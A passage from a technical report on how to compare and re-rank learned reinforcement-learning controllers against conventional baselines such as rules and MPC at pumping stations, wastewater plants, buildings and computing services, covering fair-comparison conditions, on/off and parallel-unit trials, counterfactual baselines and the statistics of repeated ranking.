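The most direct evidence comes from computing services, where controllers decide how many copies of a program to run or which machine gets which job. These services differ greatly from waterworks, but researchers can easily repeat the same workload with a different baseline. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) did this for three influential learned controllers in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*. They registered nine predictions in advance, each stating that a learned controller would suffer more than its baseline from delayed measurements, a harder workload or corrupted inputs. Seven of the nine predictions failed, but the baselines weaken this apparent support for learned controllers.

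One of the three controllers, published by Rossi and colleagues, adds and removes copies of a service as demand changes. Khilji and colleagues delayed its measurements by 10 seconds and ran it on 30 stretches of workload. Its cost was 965 units lower than that of the simple threshold controller that came with the simulator. They then changed only the baseline, to a controller written to the specification of the standard scaler in Kubernetes, the most widely used software for this job, and the advantage fell to 23 units.

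The threshold controller had failed under the delay because it acted on old readings and swung between its minimum and maximum number of copies. The replacement prevents these swings by ignoring deviations of up to 10% and waiting five minutes before scaling down. Pump rules commonly use the same two features, a dead band and a delay. The learned controller's remaining lead of 23 units also depended on tuning. Khilji and colleagues tried eight settings of the replacement, and the learned controller led in three, by at most 62 units, and lost in the other five.

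A simple baseline can be stronger than a more sophisticated one. Without the delay, both conventional controllers beat the learned one, the simple threshold by 86 units and the more sophisticated controller by 32. A researcher who chose the strongest baseline from tests without delay would therefore have chosen the threshold, which collapses under delay.

The job scheduler Decima did rather well in the same study, but the choice of baseline again complicates the result. Its published advantage was 21% over tuned conventional schedulers on a real cluster. The released code doesn't contain that comparison, and Khilji and colleagues measured an advantage of 3.0% over a scheduler that divides the machines in fixed shares. They then added a scheduler they call stronger, and Decima beat it in all four conditions they tested. But with delayed measurements, Decima led the added scheduler by about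 1.8 million units of completion time and the fixed-share scheduler by only about 0.7 million. On these figures, the added scheduler was the weaker of the two, contrary to their description.

Mateos-Bravo, Laso and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, included several baselines from the start. Their controller manages a service that draws maps of movement in a city, on three virtual machines. When the machines are busy, it can cover less of the city, use fewer data points or refresh the map less often. The baselines were:

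- a constant setting at the midpoint of each permitted range
- a reactive rule that lowers quality when load passes a threshold and raises it again afterwards
- the best of nine fixed settings, which the researchers chose for each type of workload in separate tuning runs, so in advance and not in hindsight.

The two deep reinforcement-learning controllers scored between 0.37 and 0.40 per decision, above the midpoint (0.23) but below the reactive rule (0.46) and the tuned fixed setting (about 0.55). If the midpoint had been the only baseline, the paper would have reported that the learning controllers clearly outperformed it.

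Learning did much better than the rule on one workload, which the averages don't show. Under sustained overload with strict quality requirements, the rule's score dropped to between 0.01 and 0.04, while the two learned controllers scored between 0.26 and 0.33. An operator who expects long overloads should give that result a lot of weight. The tuned fixed setting still scored higher than the learned controllers. It did so even though the load varied sixteenfold within each test run and, as Mateos-Bravo and colleagues point out, a fixed setting cannot respond when conditions change. Knowing the type of workload gave it no special advantage, since the researchers also trained the learned controllers separately for each type.

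A power grid is closer to the infrastructure this report covers, although this evidence also comes from simulation. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller entered in a contest to keep a simulated network running for a week despite line outages. The controller generates candidate actions by optimisation and other conventional methods, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and applies the best. It completed 189 of 208 final test scenarios.

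Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried learned components in three places in earlier versions. With a component that proposed extra actions, any improvement in the score was too small to detect. The best learned component for ranking actions only matched their hand-designed ranking, and a component that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. The team had a strong incentive to keep whatever scored well in the contest, so these results are fair evidence against those components. However, the team may have spent less effort on them than on the search, and it limits the finding to the models it tested.

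A controller that does nothing completed 152 of 764 practice scenarios, while one that only reconnects lines completed 92 and a published optimiser running alone completed 70. The reconnecting controller did worse than doing nothing because the contest rules cancel a simulated attack on a region if one of its attackable lines is already out of service. Its reconnections therefore led to more attacks, 3,513 against 1,226. The full controller deliberately uses this rule by keeping selected lines disconnected, which raised its completions from 679 to 706. A real attacker could pick another line and exploit the lost redundancy. Engineers, like training programs, can exploit a flaw in a simulator, and a do-nothing baseline is an easy way to notice one.

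### Evidence from physical plants

At IJmuiden, a gate and six pumps drain the canals around Amsterdam into the North Sea. The gate works only when the sea is low enough, and the cost of pumping depends on the hourly electricity price. In *Reinforcement learning for water system control*, Lambregts (2022) trained a controller to choose between them each hour and compared it with model predictive control (MPC) on a simplified model of the canals, using records from 2019 and 2020 that were not used in training.

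| | Pumping cost, two years | Time outside target range | Highest level, relative to Dutch reference level | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | €116,000 | 0.3% | −0.265 m | 37 seconds |
| MPC | €74,000 | 5.5% | −0.278 m | 3.6 hours |
| Actual operation | about €795,000 | 0.09% | −0.28 m | – |

Lambregts reports that the learned controller had about 50% higher energy costs in the comparison but computed about 300 times faster. Compared with actual operation, the same controller would save 85%. That figure is very hard to believe, because Lambregts used measured water levels to estimate how much the real station pumped, applied day-ahead electricity market prices, and calls the result a very rough estimate. The simulated controllers also received recorded inflows and sea levels instead of forecasts, so they had information about the future that the real operators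 lacked.

The comparison with MPC is better because both controllers ran on the same model, but MPC let the water leave the target range for 5.5% of the time, or about 40 days in the two years, compared with about two days for the learned controller. Some of MPC's saving therefore came from letting the water leave the range. Lambregts notes that operators might have to make MPC keep the water slightly lower, which would cost more. The 50% figure therefore probably overstates how much more the learned controller would cost than an equally safe MPC, though the thesis doesn't establish by how much.

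MPC lowered the canals two days before a large inflow in February 2020. The learned controller did not, and it produced the highest water level of any run, so it was not simply the safer one. If the edge of the target range were a strict limit, the operator would have to reject both controllers.

The difference in speed matters little for a station that acts once an hour, because MPC's 3.6 hours of computation over two years of hourly decisions is only about three-quarters of a second per decision. MPC might become too slow with a more detailed model, such as one that represents each of the six pumps separately, as Lambregts suggests.

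Another Delft thesis, *Artificial Intelligence for Optimising Water Management and Control in Critical Infrastructures* (Sacile, 2025), covers aeration, the blowing of air into wastewater so that bacteria can break down the pollution. Sacile trained two reinforcement-learning controllers on a linear model, using operating data from SUEZ Digital Solutions, and reports lower energy use and stable oxygen levels compared with "baseline control". The abstract doesn't specify the baseline, and the difference between a blower at constant speed and a well-tuned oxygen controller could account for the whole gain. Sacile concludes that the findings confirm feasibility for real-world deployment, but a linear model can't support that conclusion, whatever the baseline.

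*Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) compares a learned controller with fixed rules on real equipment, at a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory test facility where heated mannequins simulate office workers. The learned controller cooled a room for 9 days and the fixed rules for 22. On mild days the learned controller used 16.8% less energy, after a correction for outdoor temperature. It also brought in more fresh air. On hot days it had almost no advantage. On one of them it failed to lower the chilled-water temperature when the room became too warm, and a separate safety algorithm had to lower it an hour later.

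The saving on mild days was measured on real machines, but most of it has an obvious explanation. The learned controller could open the outdoor-air damper fully and cool the room with outside air, while the fixed rules kept the damper at 20% throughout the working day. An engineer can write a rule that opens the damper whenever the outside air is cool enough. Guo and colleagues did not test such a rule, so the 16.8% can't be credited to learning.

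### Conditions for a fair comparison

Every candidate should have the same sensors and forecasts. At Alcântara, the learned controller used an inflow forecast and the fixed setpoint did not, so some of the saving may come from the forecast. At the invented station, engineers could change the rule-based controller to empty the tank when heavy rain is forecast. If the learned controller still performs better, its advantage is more convincing.

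Tuning effort should also be equal, for example 20 working days and 5,000 simulated storms for each candidate. This also keeps the comparison fair to learned controllers. In a simulated building, Guo and colleagues found that one reinforcement-learning algorithm used 74% more energy than another. If they had tested only the worse one against MPC, the comparison would have unfairly favoured conventional control. The final comparison has to use storms that nobody used for tuning. Mateos-Bravo and colleagues followed this principle by using separate random seeds for training, for tuning the fixed setting and for the final evaluation.

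All candidates must face the same hard limits and keep them. Otherwise, as IJmuiden shows, a cost comparison is meaningless. In simulation, engineers can widen each controller's safety margin until the controller stays below 4.0 metres in every agreed storm, and only then compare energy use. They exclude any candidate that can't do this at any margin.

Giving every candidate the same disturbances is difficult. On a real plant the weather differs from day to day, so Guo and colleagues had to correct for temperature. In simulation, the test itself can disadvantage one candidate. Khilji and colleagues delayed the decisions of a learned job scheduler and of its baseline equally. But when a delayed decision was no longer possible, their software made the baseline do nothing, which happened in 68.6% of steps. When they let the baseline start the first job that fitted instead, the learned scheduler's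 lead shrank by 63%, though it stayed ahead. In the grid contest, the same random seed produces the same schedule of attacks, but each controller's actions affect which attacks take place.

The cost measure used to compare controllers should not be identical to the training reward. *Understanding the potential for reinforcement learning based WRRF control optimization* uses the cost function of a standard simulated wastewater plant, with variations, as the reward, and compares the trained controllers with the plant's baseline operation. This function is sensible and covers energy, sludge disposal and pollution. But training fits a controller to that exact function, along with any gaps in it, and the baseline lacks this advantage unless engineers tune it to the same function.

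If the reward at the pumping station counts energy and tank level but not pump starts, the learned controller might save 6% of the energy by switching the pumps 40 times a day, and wear them out. The operator wants the reward to resemble the real cost, so some overlap between the reward and the comparison's measures is unavoidable. The comparison should add what the reward omits, such as pump starts and manual interventions, and measure energy use at the electricity meter. In the ARGOS study, a simple rule beat the learned controllers even though the score was their own training reward, which makes the result more convincing.

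### When the plant cannot afford the best baseline

A defender of learned control can reply that a perfectly tuned baseline may cost more to maintain than the plant can afford. Guo and colleagues write that MPC for a large building needs experts to build and calibrate the model, and that a design for one building is hard to transfer to the next. A small water company may have only one control engineer. If nobody will retune the rules every season, the neglected rules are the realistic baseline, and the 6% saving is a fairer measure than the 3 points.

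Upkeep should count in the comparison, but learned controllers need it too. To train theirs with reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues still needed a simulator of the room and its cooling equipment, which they had to calibrate with two months of measurements. When the plant changes, somebody has to update the simulator, retrain the controller and repeat the tests before activation. If the conventional rules also serve as the fallback, the operator has to maintain them as well.

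Adding upkeep to each candidate's cost brings the argument down to numbers. Suppose the pumping station pays €200,000 a year for electricity under the current rules, and that the candidates require different amounts of extra engineering:

| | Electricity saved per year | Extra upkeep per year | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned rules | €6,000 | €1,000 | €5,000 |
| MPC | €10,000 | €9,000 | €1,000 |
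| Learned controller | €12,000 | €8,000 | €4,000 |

Here the retuned rules have the highest net saving, although they use the most energy. At a station with ten times the electricity bill and the same upkeep, the net saving would be €59,000 for the retuned rules, €91,000 for MPC and €112,000 for the learned controller. Even an operator who will never install MPC could pay a consultant to simulate it once and find out how much of the saving conventional control could achieve.

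## How are controllers re-ranked once the plant is running?

After activation, the operator has real electricity bills and tank levels to go by, but only for the controller that was running. If the learned controller ran the invented pumping station on Tuesday, no meter shows what the current rules would have used that day. Write Y_d(A) for the cost of day d under controller A, and Y_d(B) for the cost of the same day under controller B. The operator wants to know the difference

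D_d = Y_d(A) − Y_d(B)

but never observes more than one of its two terms. There are four main ways to fill in the other.

| Method | What stands in for the missing result | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| On/off trial | the same plant on a nearby day | effects that carry over from one block of time to the next |
| Parallel units | a similar unit on the same day | differences between the units |
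| Counterfactual baseline | a prediction from weather and load | errors in the prediction |
| Digital twin | a simulation that engineers keep updating with plant data | errors in the simulation, which may favour a controller trained on it |

### Taking turns on one plant

An on/off trial alternates two controllers on the same plant in planned blocks of time. It tests them on real pumps in real weather and needs no model. The operator should fix the schedule beforehand, ideally by drawing lots for which controller goes first in each pair of blocks. Otherwise staff will tend to switch the learned controller off when a storm is coming, and it will look good partly because it ran on the easy days. If staff do have to stop it in a storm, that day should still count as one of the learned controller's days.

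Carry-over arises because each controller starts with the plant as the other left it. If the learned controller hands over a tank at 3.5 metres, the current rules start their day with a short lift and get credit for lower pumping costs that are due to the starting level. At the pumping station, the operator can deal with this by ignoring the first hour of each block, since pumping 300 litres a second with no inflow lowers the tank by a metre in about 11 minutes.

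Other plants have much longer memories. A building's concrete stores heat for days, and the mix of bacteria in a treatment tank may take weeks to change. Suppose a controller affects cost in proportion to some slow state of this kind, and a fraction φ of that state persists from one day to the next. If the two controllers alternate daily, the trial shows only the fraction

(1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

of the difference that would appear if each ran permanently. With φ = 0.5 that is a third, and with φ = 0.9 it is about 5%. In the second case, blocks of 30 days would show about 45% of the lasting difference, or 81% if the operator discarded the first half of every block. But a year then yields only six pairs of blocks, and half the data goes to waste.

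### Running two units side by side

Some plants have several similar units, so two controllers can run on the same day in the same weather. *Smart process control halves nitrous oxide emissions at Panheel WWTP* (Mulders, Hanneman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at a Dutch wastewater plant with two identical reactors. One reactor kept its standard settings while the other ran six new control strategies. The paper reports that emissions of nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, fell by 45%. It doesn't present the strategies as machine learning, but the test design would suit a learned controller equally well.

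Nominally identical units can still differ in their sensors, wear or the water they receive. Mulders and colleagues therefore applied the new settings to the reference reactor as well, and its emissions immediately dropped to the same low level. They call this proof that the settings caused the reduction. It is good evidence, because a fixed difference between the reactors could not make the reference reactor improve. However, neither reactor was then running the old settings, and emissions at Panheel peak in summer, so a seasonal fall at that time would have looked similar. The account also comes from Haskoning, which supplies the process, along with the plant's owner and a university researcher.

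A full swap, in which the two units exchange controllers, separates the controller's effect from the difference between the units more clearly. Suppose the learned controller appears to save 10% when it runs unit 1 and the conventional controller runs unit 2, but only 2% after the swap. If the difference between the units stayed constant, it raised the first figure and lowered the second by the same amount. The learned controller's effect is then the average, a 6% saving, and the difference between the units explains why each measurement was 4 points away from it.

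### Amsterdam-West

The Amsterdam-West wastewater plant combines on/off periods with a comparison lane. It can treat about as much pollution as a million people produce (one million population equivalents). According to van der Helm, in *Intelligent control for wastewater treatment*, nitrous oxide from sewage treatment accounts for almost half the climate footprint of the plant's operator, Waternet. AI control began on one of the plant's seven lanes in July 2022, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Nitrous oxide emission reduction RWZI Amsterdam-West*, whose March 2025 version lists the AI agent as still in use. Operators set the agent's bounds and switch it on and off.

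The agent chooses the oxygen setpoint for aeration. Zandvoort, Jacobs and van der Helm (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Processturing voor Lachgas (N2O) Emissiereductie RWZI Amsterdam West* that they trained it by reinforcement learning in a digital twin, with a reward based on nitrous oxide and energy. They built the twin purely from plant data because the theory of how nitrous oxide forms is still incomplete. That is a sensible reason, but it also means the twin cannot provide an independent test of the agent trained in it.

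Their presentation compares periods with the agent on and off, and the agent's lane with a reference lane called AT1. Using both comparisons can remove biases that either alone would leave in place. Suppose emissions in the agent's lane fall from 100 to 60 units between an off period and an on period, while those in the reference lane fall from 90 to 70. Season and weather can account for 20 of the 40 units, which leaves 20 for the agent. This estimate holds if the two lanes would have changed by the same amount without the agent. They might not have, since a separate algorithm continuously adjusts how much water each lane receives.

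Zandvoort and colleagues conclude that process control can lower nitrous oxide emissions and that the trained agent can run the process well and safely, but that the long-term effects of continuous control on emissions and on the mix of bacteria are hard to establish. Carry-over would explain part of the difficulty. If the bacteria adapt over weeks, a short on period ends before they have finished, and any change that did occur carries into the next off period. The team planned to leave the agent on for more of the time, which should make lasting effects easier to see but leaves fewer off periods for comparison.

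Later documents report more improvement in the test design than in the evidence. According to Waternet's *Onderzoek & Innovatie Werk in beeld 2024* (2024), engineers made the reference lane ready for AI control in late 2024 to measure the agent's effect better and explain differences between the tanks. This makes a full swap possible. Waternet also now distinguishes between summer and winter models. That may well suit the process, but as with the version change at Yokkaichi, earlier results do not automatically apply to the new models.

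At a trade fair in January 2025, Struker said that emissions seem able to fall by as much as 50% under AI control (*De waterketenvisie 1853 nog steeds actueel!*, 2025). The slide gives no period, comparison or margin of error. Seasons alone can produce large differences. *Forecasting nitrous oxide emissions from a full-scale wastewater treatment plant*, which uses data from Amsterdam-West, describes seasonal variation strong enough to make accurate prediction difficult. Waternet's research plan for 2025, *Onderzoek & Innovatie Programma Jaarplan & Kennisagenda 2025* (van der Hoek, Motelica and colleagues, 2025), lists publication of the results as work in progress. Until a full evaluation is available, the 50% is best treated as a promising estimate. The case gives much better support to van der Helm's more modest conclusion that real-time AI control of such a plant is possible in practice.

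Other Dutch operators have also had difficulty demonstrating a controller's effect. *Sturing in de afvalwaterketen en effluentkwaliteit*, a slide deck from STOWA, the Dutch water authorities' research foundation, covers neural-network control at the Raalte plant and a control trial in the sewers of Zwolle. The words "Effect aantonen?" (demonstrate the effect?) and then "Help!" appear after the Zwolle trial.

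### Predicting what the incumbent would have used

When a plant has no spare unit, engineers can fit a model to days when the incumbent was in charge, and use it to predict what the incumbent would have consumed on later days. The saving on day d is then

S_d = Ê_d − E_d

where Ê_d is the predicted energy use and E_d is the metered use under the new controller.

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built such a baseline for a hotel's cooling system. It is a regression that relies mainly on humidity and on how far the day's temperature exceeds 20.25 °C. Over 46 held-out days when the conventional system was in charge, the predicted total was within 0.07% of the metered total.

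Luck probably accounts for much of that figure. The baseline's typical error on a single day was between 8.6% and 13.1%, depending on the test period. Even if daily errors were independent and typically only 8.6%, the total over 46 days should be off by about 8.6/√46, or 1.3%. Errors on neighbouring days tend to be in the same direction, and with the correlation of 0.7 that Ali and colleagues assume elsewhere, the expected error is about 3%.

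The baseline did much worse in another test, on 43 days. Its predictions were biased by 7.85%, above the 5% limit that Ali and colleagues had set. The bias arose because the hotel used 26% more energy in December 2025 than a year earlier for the same peak heat and moisture outdoors. If the operator had activated a learned controller just before that change, the extra energy use would have counted against the controller, and a real saving of 6% could have looked like a loss. Ali and colleagues still deployed the baseline, but a bias distorts the estimated saving even when its cause is known.

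Refitting the baseline on a longer history of 607 days cut the error in the total from 6.05% to 1.38% on the same test period. But to keep the baseline current, the operator has to return the plant to the incumbent controller now and then, so a counterfactual baseline works best alongside an on/off trial. Engineers can also fit a baseline only for a controller that has run the plant long enough to leave a record, which rules out an MPC that has never run.

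Ali and colleagues calculate how long a trial against their baseline would take. At 68% confidence, measuring a 10% saving to within half its size takes about four weeks, and a 5% saving takes about four months. At the more usual 95% confidence, the same formula gives a trial nearly four times as long, so an operator would need more than a year to establish that a 5% saving lies between 2.5% and 7.5%.

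### A simulator that misled, and a controller that learns every night

The same project shows what can go wrong with a digital twin. Ali and colleagues first trained their valve controller in a simulator built from the building's records. The simulator took a state and an action, found the most similar recorded moments, and returned what had happened next. For some units, it linked open valves to hot rooms instead of to cooling, the error Lippi warns of in models fitted to an incumbent controller's records.

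The simulator's energy readings were also unreliable. In the raw data, valve opening and energy use rose and fell together, but in the simulator they moved in opposite directions on 26 of 45 units, so Ali and colleagues had to impose the right relationship by hand. In one simulated comparison, the learned controller cut comfort violations from 57.4% to 42.3% while using about 10% less energy. They rightly treat this as a result about the simulator. A ranking based on that result would have measured how well each controller suited the simulator's errors.

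The second version therefore learns directly from recorded operation instead of a simulator, on a small computer in the building. At two o'clock each night, the program adjusts the controller up to 10,000 times using the day's records and older ones. It then scores the result on records from Sundays that it has kept out of training. If the new controller passes, the program replaces the running one in a single step between two control decisions, so that a half-updated controller never acts. Engineers can restore the old controller by copying a file.

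In an early sixty-day replay, nightly learning moved the controller's valve positions 49 to 90 percentage points away from the incumbent's. Ali and colleagues then added a term that penalises departures from the actions of an already deployed version. Separate fixed rules, which they call a safety envelope, limit each change in valve position to 10 percentage points per five-minute step and hold each position for a minimum time. The system can also take control away from the learned controller automatically, but only once the measured violation rate reaches 60%, which is far too late for a hard limit such as the level in a storm-water tank.

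Nightly learning complicates re-ranking because Monday's results come from a version of the controller that is no longer running on Tuesday. An operator can still compare the whole procedure, including the nightly updates, with a conventional controller. A good month then shows that the procedure worked for that month, but it is weaker evidence about the version running at the end. The nightly scores don't supply the missing evidence, since they measure how a candidate relates to past data, such as how far it departs from the incumbent and whether it departs in the physically right direction. They are computed before anyone has observed the candidate's effect on the building.

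The learned valve controller has run in shadow mode on 104 units since September 2026, but it has never controlled a valve in a real building. It responds in under 0.2 seconds, and its output follows room temperature in the right direction, except on one class of unit that was missing from its training, where the output jumps between extremes. There are no results for comfort or energy, and the energy meter was awaiting repair. Ali and colleagues say their evidence establishes that the controller is fit to take control. That is generous, given the jumping and that they haven't yet reported how the nightly version is doing against their own four-week criteria. They are right that only an active trial can show an improvement, and they plan one that alternates days.

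### A ranking rule

Whichever method supplies the missing results, the operator needs a rule for acting on them, and should write it down before seeing the data. One workable rule is:

1. Exclude any controller that fails a hard limit.
2. For each remaining controller, average the paired cost differences from the incumbent and put a 95% interval around the average.
3. Replace the incumbent only if the whole interval lies beyond a margin chosen in advance.
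4. If several controllers pass, compare them directly with each other, and settle ties on grounds other than cost.

Suppose the four candidates at the pumping station take daily turns in random order for 240 days. The operator sorts the days into 60 sets of four with similar rain, one day for each candidate. Each set gives one difference between any two candidates, so any two can be compared over 60 pairs of days. A wet day costs far more than a dry one whichever controller runs the pumps, and comparing days with similar rain removes most of that variation.

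Suppose the paired differences have a standard deviation of 12 points, where 100 points is the average cost per cubic metre under the current rules. The standard error of an average difference is then 12/√60, or about 1.5 points, and the 95% interval extends 3.1 points either way. The tank did not reach 4.0 metres under any candidate, so all four remain eligible. The operator also counts the days on which the tank passed a warning level of 3.6 metres.

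| | Saving over current rules | 95% interval | Days above warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | – | – | 0 |
| Retuned rules | 3 points | −0.1 to 6.1 | 0 |
| MPC | 5 points | 1.9 to 8.1 | 0 |
| Learned controller | 6 points | 2.9 to 9.1 | 2 |

The margin should cover the cost of changing controllers. At a station with an electricity bill of €2 million, the extra upkeep estimated earlier comes to less than half a point for either MPC or the learned controller, so a margin of 1 point leaves room for the cost of the changeover. Both controllers pass, but the retuned rules don't. The result is the same if the intervals are widened to 3.8 points either way to allow for three comparisons with the incumbent. At a station with a bill of €200,000, the same upkeep would come to 4 points or more, so neither controller would pass and the current rules would stay.

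At the larger station, the operator still has to choose between the top two controllers. The learned controller leads MPC by 1 point, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.1, so the trial doesn't show which is cheaper. The operator would need 576 paired days for a 1-point lead to equal two standard errors. That would take more than three years even with only two controllers taking turns, and by then the pumps and the district will have changed.

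### What two warnings warrant

The two days above the warning level don't trigger exclusion, because the warning level is not the hard limit, and they don't prove that the learned controller is more dangerous. If all four candidates were equally likely to exceed 3.6 metres, and the two warnings came from different sets of days, the chance that both would occur under the learned controller would be 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6%, and the chance that both would occur under the same controller, whichever it was, would be 25%.

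The operator also has evidence besides these odds. When a controller saves energy by keeping the tank fuller, the water is more likely to pass the warning level, so the warnings fit a known mechanism. Engineers should check how high the water rose on those two days, how long it stayed there and whether a pump was out of service. They can also simulate both storms with all four candidates. If the water would have reached 3.6 metres under MPC too, the storms explain the warnings better than the learned controller does.

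If the investigation doesn't clear the learned controller, the operator has good reason to choose MPC. The two are tied on cost, and the learned controller has twice used up part of the margin before a flood. Choosing MPC gives up an estimated 1 point, worth €20,000 a year if the difference is real, which seems a reasonable price for keeping more storage free. MPC's clean record over 60 days is weak evidence about rare floods, so preferring it to the learned controller doesn't mean it is safe. Engineers could also give the learned controller a larger safety margin and enter it in the next comparison as a new candidate.

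### Why the winner disappoints

The top-ranked controller's estimated saving is usually too high. Each estimate is the true saving plus a random error, and the controller that ranks first is more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, it averages 0.56 standard errors with two candidates, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

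The relevant standard error is that of a single controller's result. In the 60-day trial this is about 1.1 points, which corresponds to about 1.5 points for the difference between two controllers. If all four candidates were equally good, the first-placed one would still show an average saving of about 1.1 points over the current rules. That is the whole margin in the example, so the rule uses the lower end of the interval rather than the estimate.

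Repeated ranking makes the effect costly. Among four equally good candidates, the previous winner loses first place three times out of four by chance alone. An operator who always switched to the leader would keep paying for changeovers, and after each one would find that the new controller saved less than estimated. The operator could easily mistake this shortfall for a controller that is getting worse.

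To get an uninflated estimate of the saving for the budget, the operator can choose the winner on 40 of the 60 paired days and measure its saving on the other 20, but this raises the standard error to 2.7 points. It is often better to choose on all 60 days and then compare the winner with the old incumbent in a new on/off trial.

### Ranking by operating condition

A single ranking may also hide that different controllers do best in different conditions. In the ARGOS study of computing services, the learned controllers performed worse than a simple rule on average but clearly better under sustained overload. At the pumping station, the learned controller might be best in dry weather and MPC in storms, and the operator could use each in those conditions.

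In *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, Gassert and Althoff (2024) proposed a scheme that chooses between a conventional controller and a learning agent at every step. They call it training in shadow mode, although the agent's outputs do reach the plant. Each controller proposes an action for the current state s. The agent's value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow an action, scores both proposals, and the action with the higher score is applied. In a second version, the agent has an extra output for requesting control.

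The scheme was tested on a simulated task in which a point has to reach a goal in a square, usually with a wall in it. The conventional controller heads straight for the goal and gets stuck if the wall is in the way. The agent failed to learn the task alone. The combination clearly outperformed the conventional controller alone, although that controller still supplied the action in over 90% of steps. The agent mostly took over behind the wall, where the conventional controller gets stuck.

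This result is attractive, but Gassert and Althoff go well beyond it when they claim that the method can readily be deployed on a wide variety of systems. In their task, a point that hits the wall just stays where it was. The agent's proposals are also evaluated by its own value function, which may be badly wrong in states the agent has rarely visited. If the error favours the agent, it gets control in states where there is no evidence that it performs well.

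Engineers at a plant can define a few conditions themselves, such as dry weather and storms, and use measured results to rank the candidates separately in each. This leaves less data for each ranking. If 12 of the 60 paired days are stormy, the standard error for storms is 12/√12, about 3.5 points, and the 95% interval extends more than 7 points either way. None of the savings in the example would be distinguishable from chance variation. The winner's estimate is also inflated in each condition.

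Ranking the controllers separately for dry and wet weather also leaves out the effect of switching between them. The dry-weather controller determines how full the tank is when rain begins, so one that ranks first on dry days because it keeps the tank full can leave the wet-weather controller too little spare capacity at the start of each storm. If the forecast keeps changing, control may pass back and forth between the two. The operator should therefore test the combination, including the switching rule, as a fifth candidate.

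## How often should the ranking be repeated?

The 240-day trial at the pumping station ranks four candidates on one set of pumps, in one year's weather, with one version of the learned controller. All three will change, so the operator has to repeat the comparison at some point. Waiting too long leaves the plant running on a controller that is no longer the best, but acting on new results too often makes the choice of controller depend on random variation.

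No common interval seems to exist in guidance or in practice. CISA asks infrastructure operators to validate their AI systems continuously, audit them regularly and hold regular review sessions with vendors, governance boards and plant staff, but its sections on governance and monitoring give no intervals. Operators therefore have to work out an interval for their own plant.

### Three clocks

The right interval depends on how fast the plant and its load change, how fast evidence accumulates, and how often engineers update the learned controller.

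The pumping station's load changes with the seasons, and its pumps wear over years. A comparison should last long enough to include the wet season, but end before wear or new construction in the district makes the early results irrelevant. Evidence accumulates faster when the difference between the controllers is large and their costs vary little from day to day. Each controller also has to stay the same until the comparison ends. If a comparison takes five months and engineers retrain the controller every month, no version runs long enough to be ranked. The problem is most extreme for a controller that learns every night, like the one for cooling valves, because each version runs for only a day.

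Ali and colleagues designed that cooling system's software to run its tasks on separate schedules, so that a delay in one doesn't hold up the others. The software makes control decisions every five minutes, learns at night, calculates savings once a day and refits the energy baseline every quarter. The quarterly refit keeps the baseline current, but it isn't a schedule for re-ranking controllers.

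If a learned controller would change before the comparison ends, the operator can freeze it until then while engineers train its successor offline. The frozen controller may become outdated if the plant changes quickly. Alternatively, the operator can run a shorter comparison that detects only larger differences in performance.

### How long the evidence takes

Suppose the operator alternates two controllers daily, and the paired differences in cost have a standard deviation of σ. To detect a saving of δ, the operator needs about

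n = ( (1.96 + 0.84) · σ / δ )²

pairs of days. The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, so that two equally good controllers appear different one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a real saving of δ four times out of five. With a standard deviation of 12% and a saving of 4%, the formula gives (2.80 × 3)², or about 71 pairs. These take 142 days.

The formula assumes that each difference is independent of the others. At a real plant, weather that favours one controller may last a week, so neighbouring differences tend to be alike. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, deal with the same problem at Meta, where the same users contribute data on consecutive days of a test. They replace the number of measurements, t, with an effective number

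n_eff = t² / Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ

where Rᵢⱼ is the correlation between measurements i and j, and the sum includes every combination of i and j. If the measurements are independent, only the t terms with i = j count, and the effective number is t. Suppose instead that neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.5 (a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.5), which halves with each further step. The sum is then about 3t, so three pairs of days contain as much information as one independent pair. The operator needs about 212 pairs, which take 14 months.

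| Saving to detect | Pairs if independent | Time needed | Pairs with autocorrelation of 0.5 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 18 | 5 weeks | 53 | 3.5 months |
| 4% | 71 | 4.7 months | 212 | 14 months |
| 2% | 283 | 1.5 years | 848 | 4.6 years |

Perini and colleagues estimate the correlations from tests in which both groups of users receive the same version. An operator can similarly take records from a period when only the incumbent ran, label alternate days A and B, and calculate the differences between them. Any apparent saving is then noise, so the differences also give a rough estimate of σ before the trial begins.

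### The cost of looking every month

If the ranking were repeated every month, changes in it would mostly be due to chance. A month of alternation gives 15 pairs. Even if the pairs are independent, the standard error is 3.1 points, and the test detects a real 4% saving in only about one month out of four. In about one month out of ten, the better controller appears to be the worse one. If all four candidates take turns, each runs for only seven or eight days a month, and the standard error of a difference rises to 4.4 points, which is more than the 3-point difference between the retuned rules and the learned controller in the 240-day trial.

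Repeating the test adds false alarms. If the operator runs a separate test at the 5% level on each month's data, and the controllers are equally good, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve independent tests is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

Testing all the data collected so far is better than testing each month's data separately, because successive tests then share most of their data and false alarms increase more slowly. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, five equally spaced looks at accumulating data raise a 5% false-alarm rate to 14.2%, and 100 looks raise it to 37.4%. If two controllers performed equally well, an engineer who checked a dashboard after each of 100 pairs and switched the first time the difference looked significant would have a 37.4% chance of switching.

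A stricter threshold at each look keeps repeated looks from raising the overall false-alarm rate. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical trials, credits Klim McPherson with showing in 1974 that ten looks at the usual 5% threshold raise that rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% per look brings it back to 5%.

### Limits that allow for repeated looks

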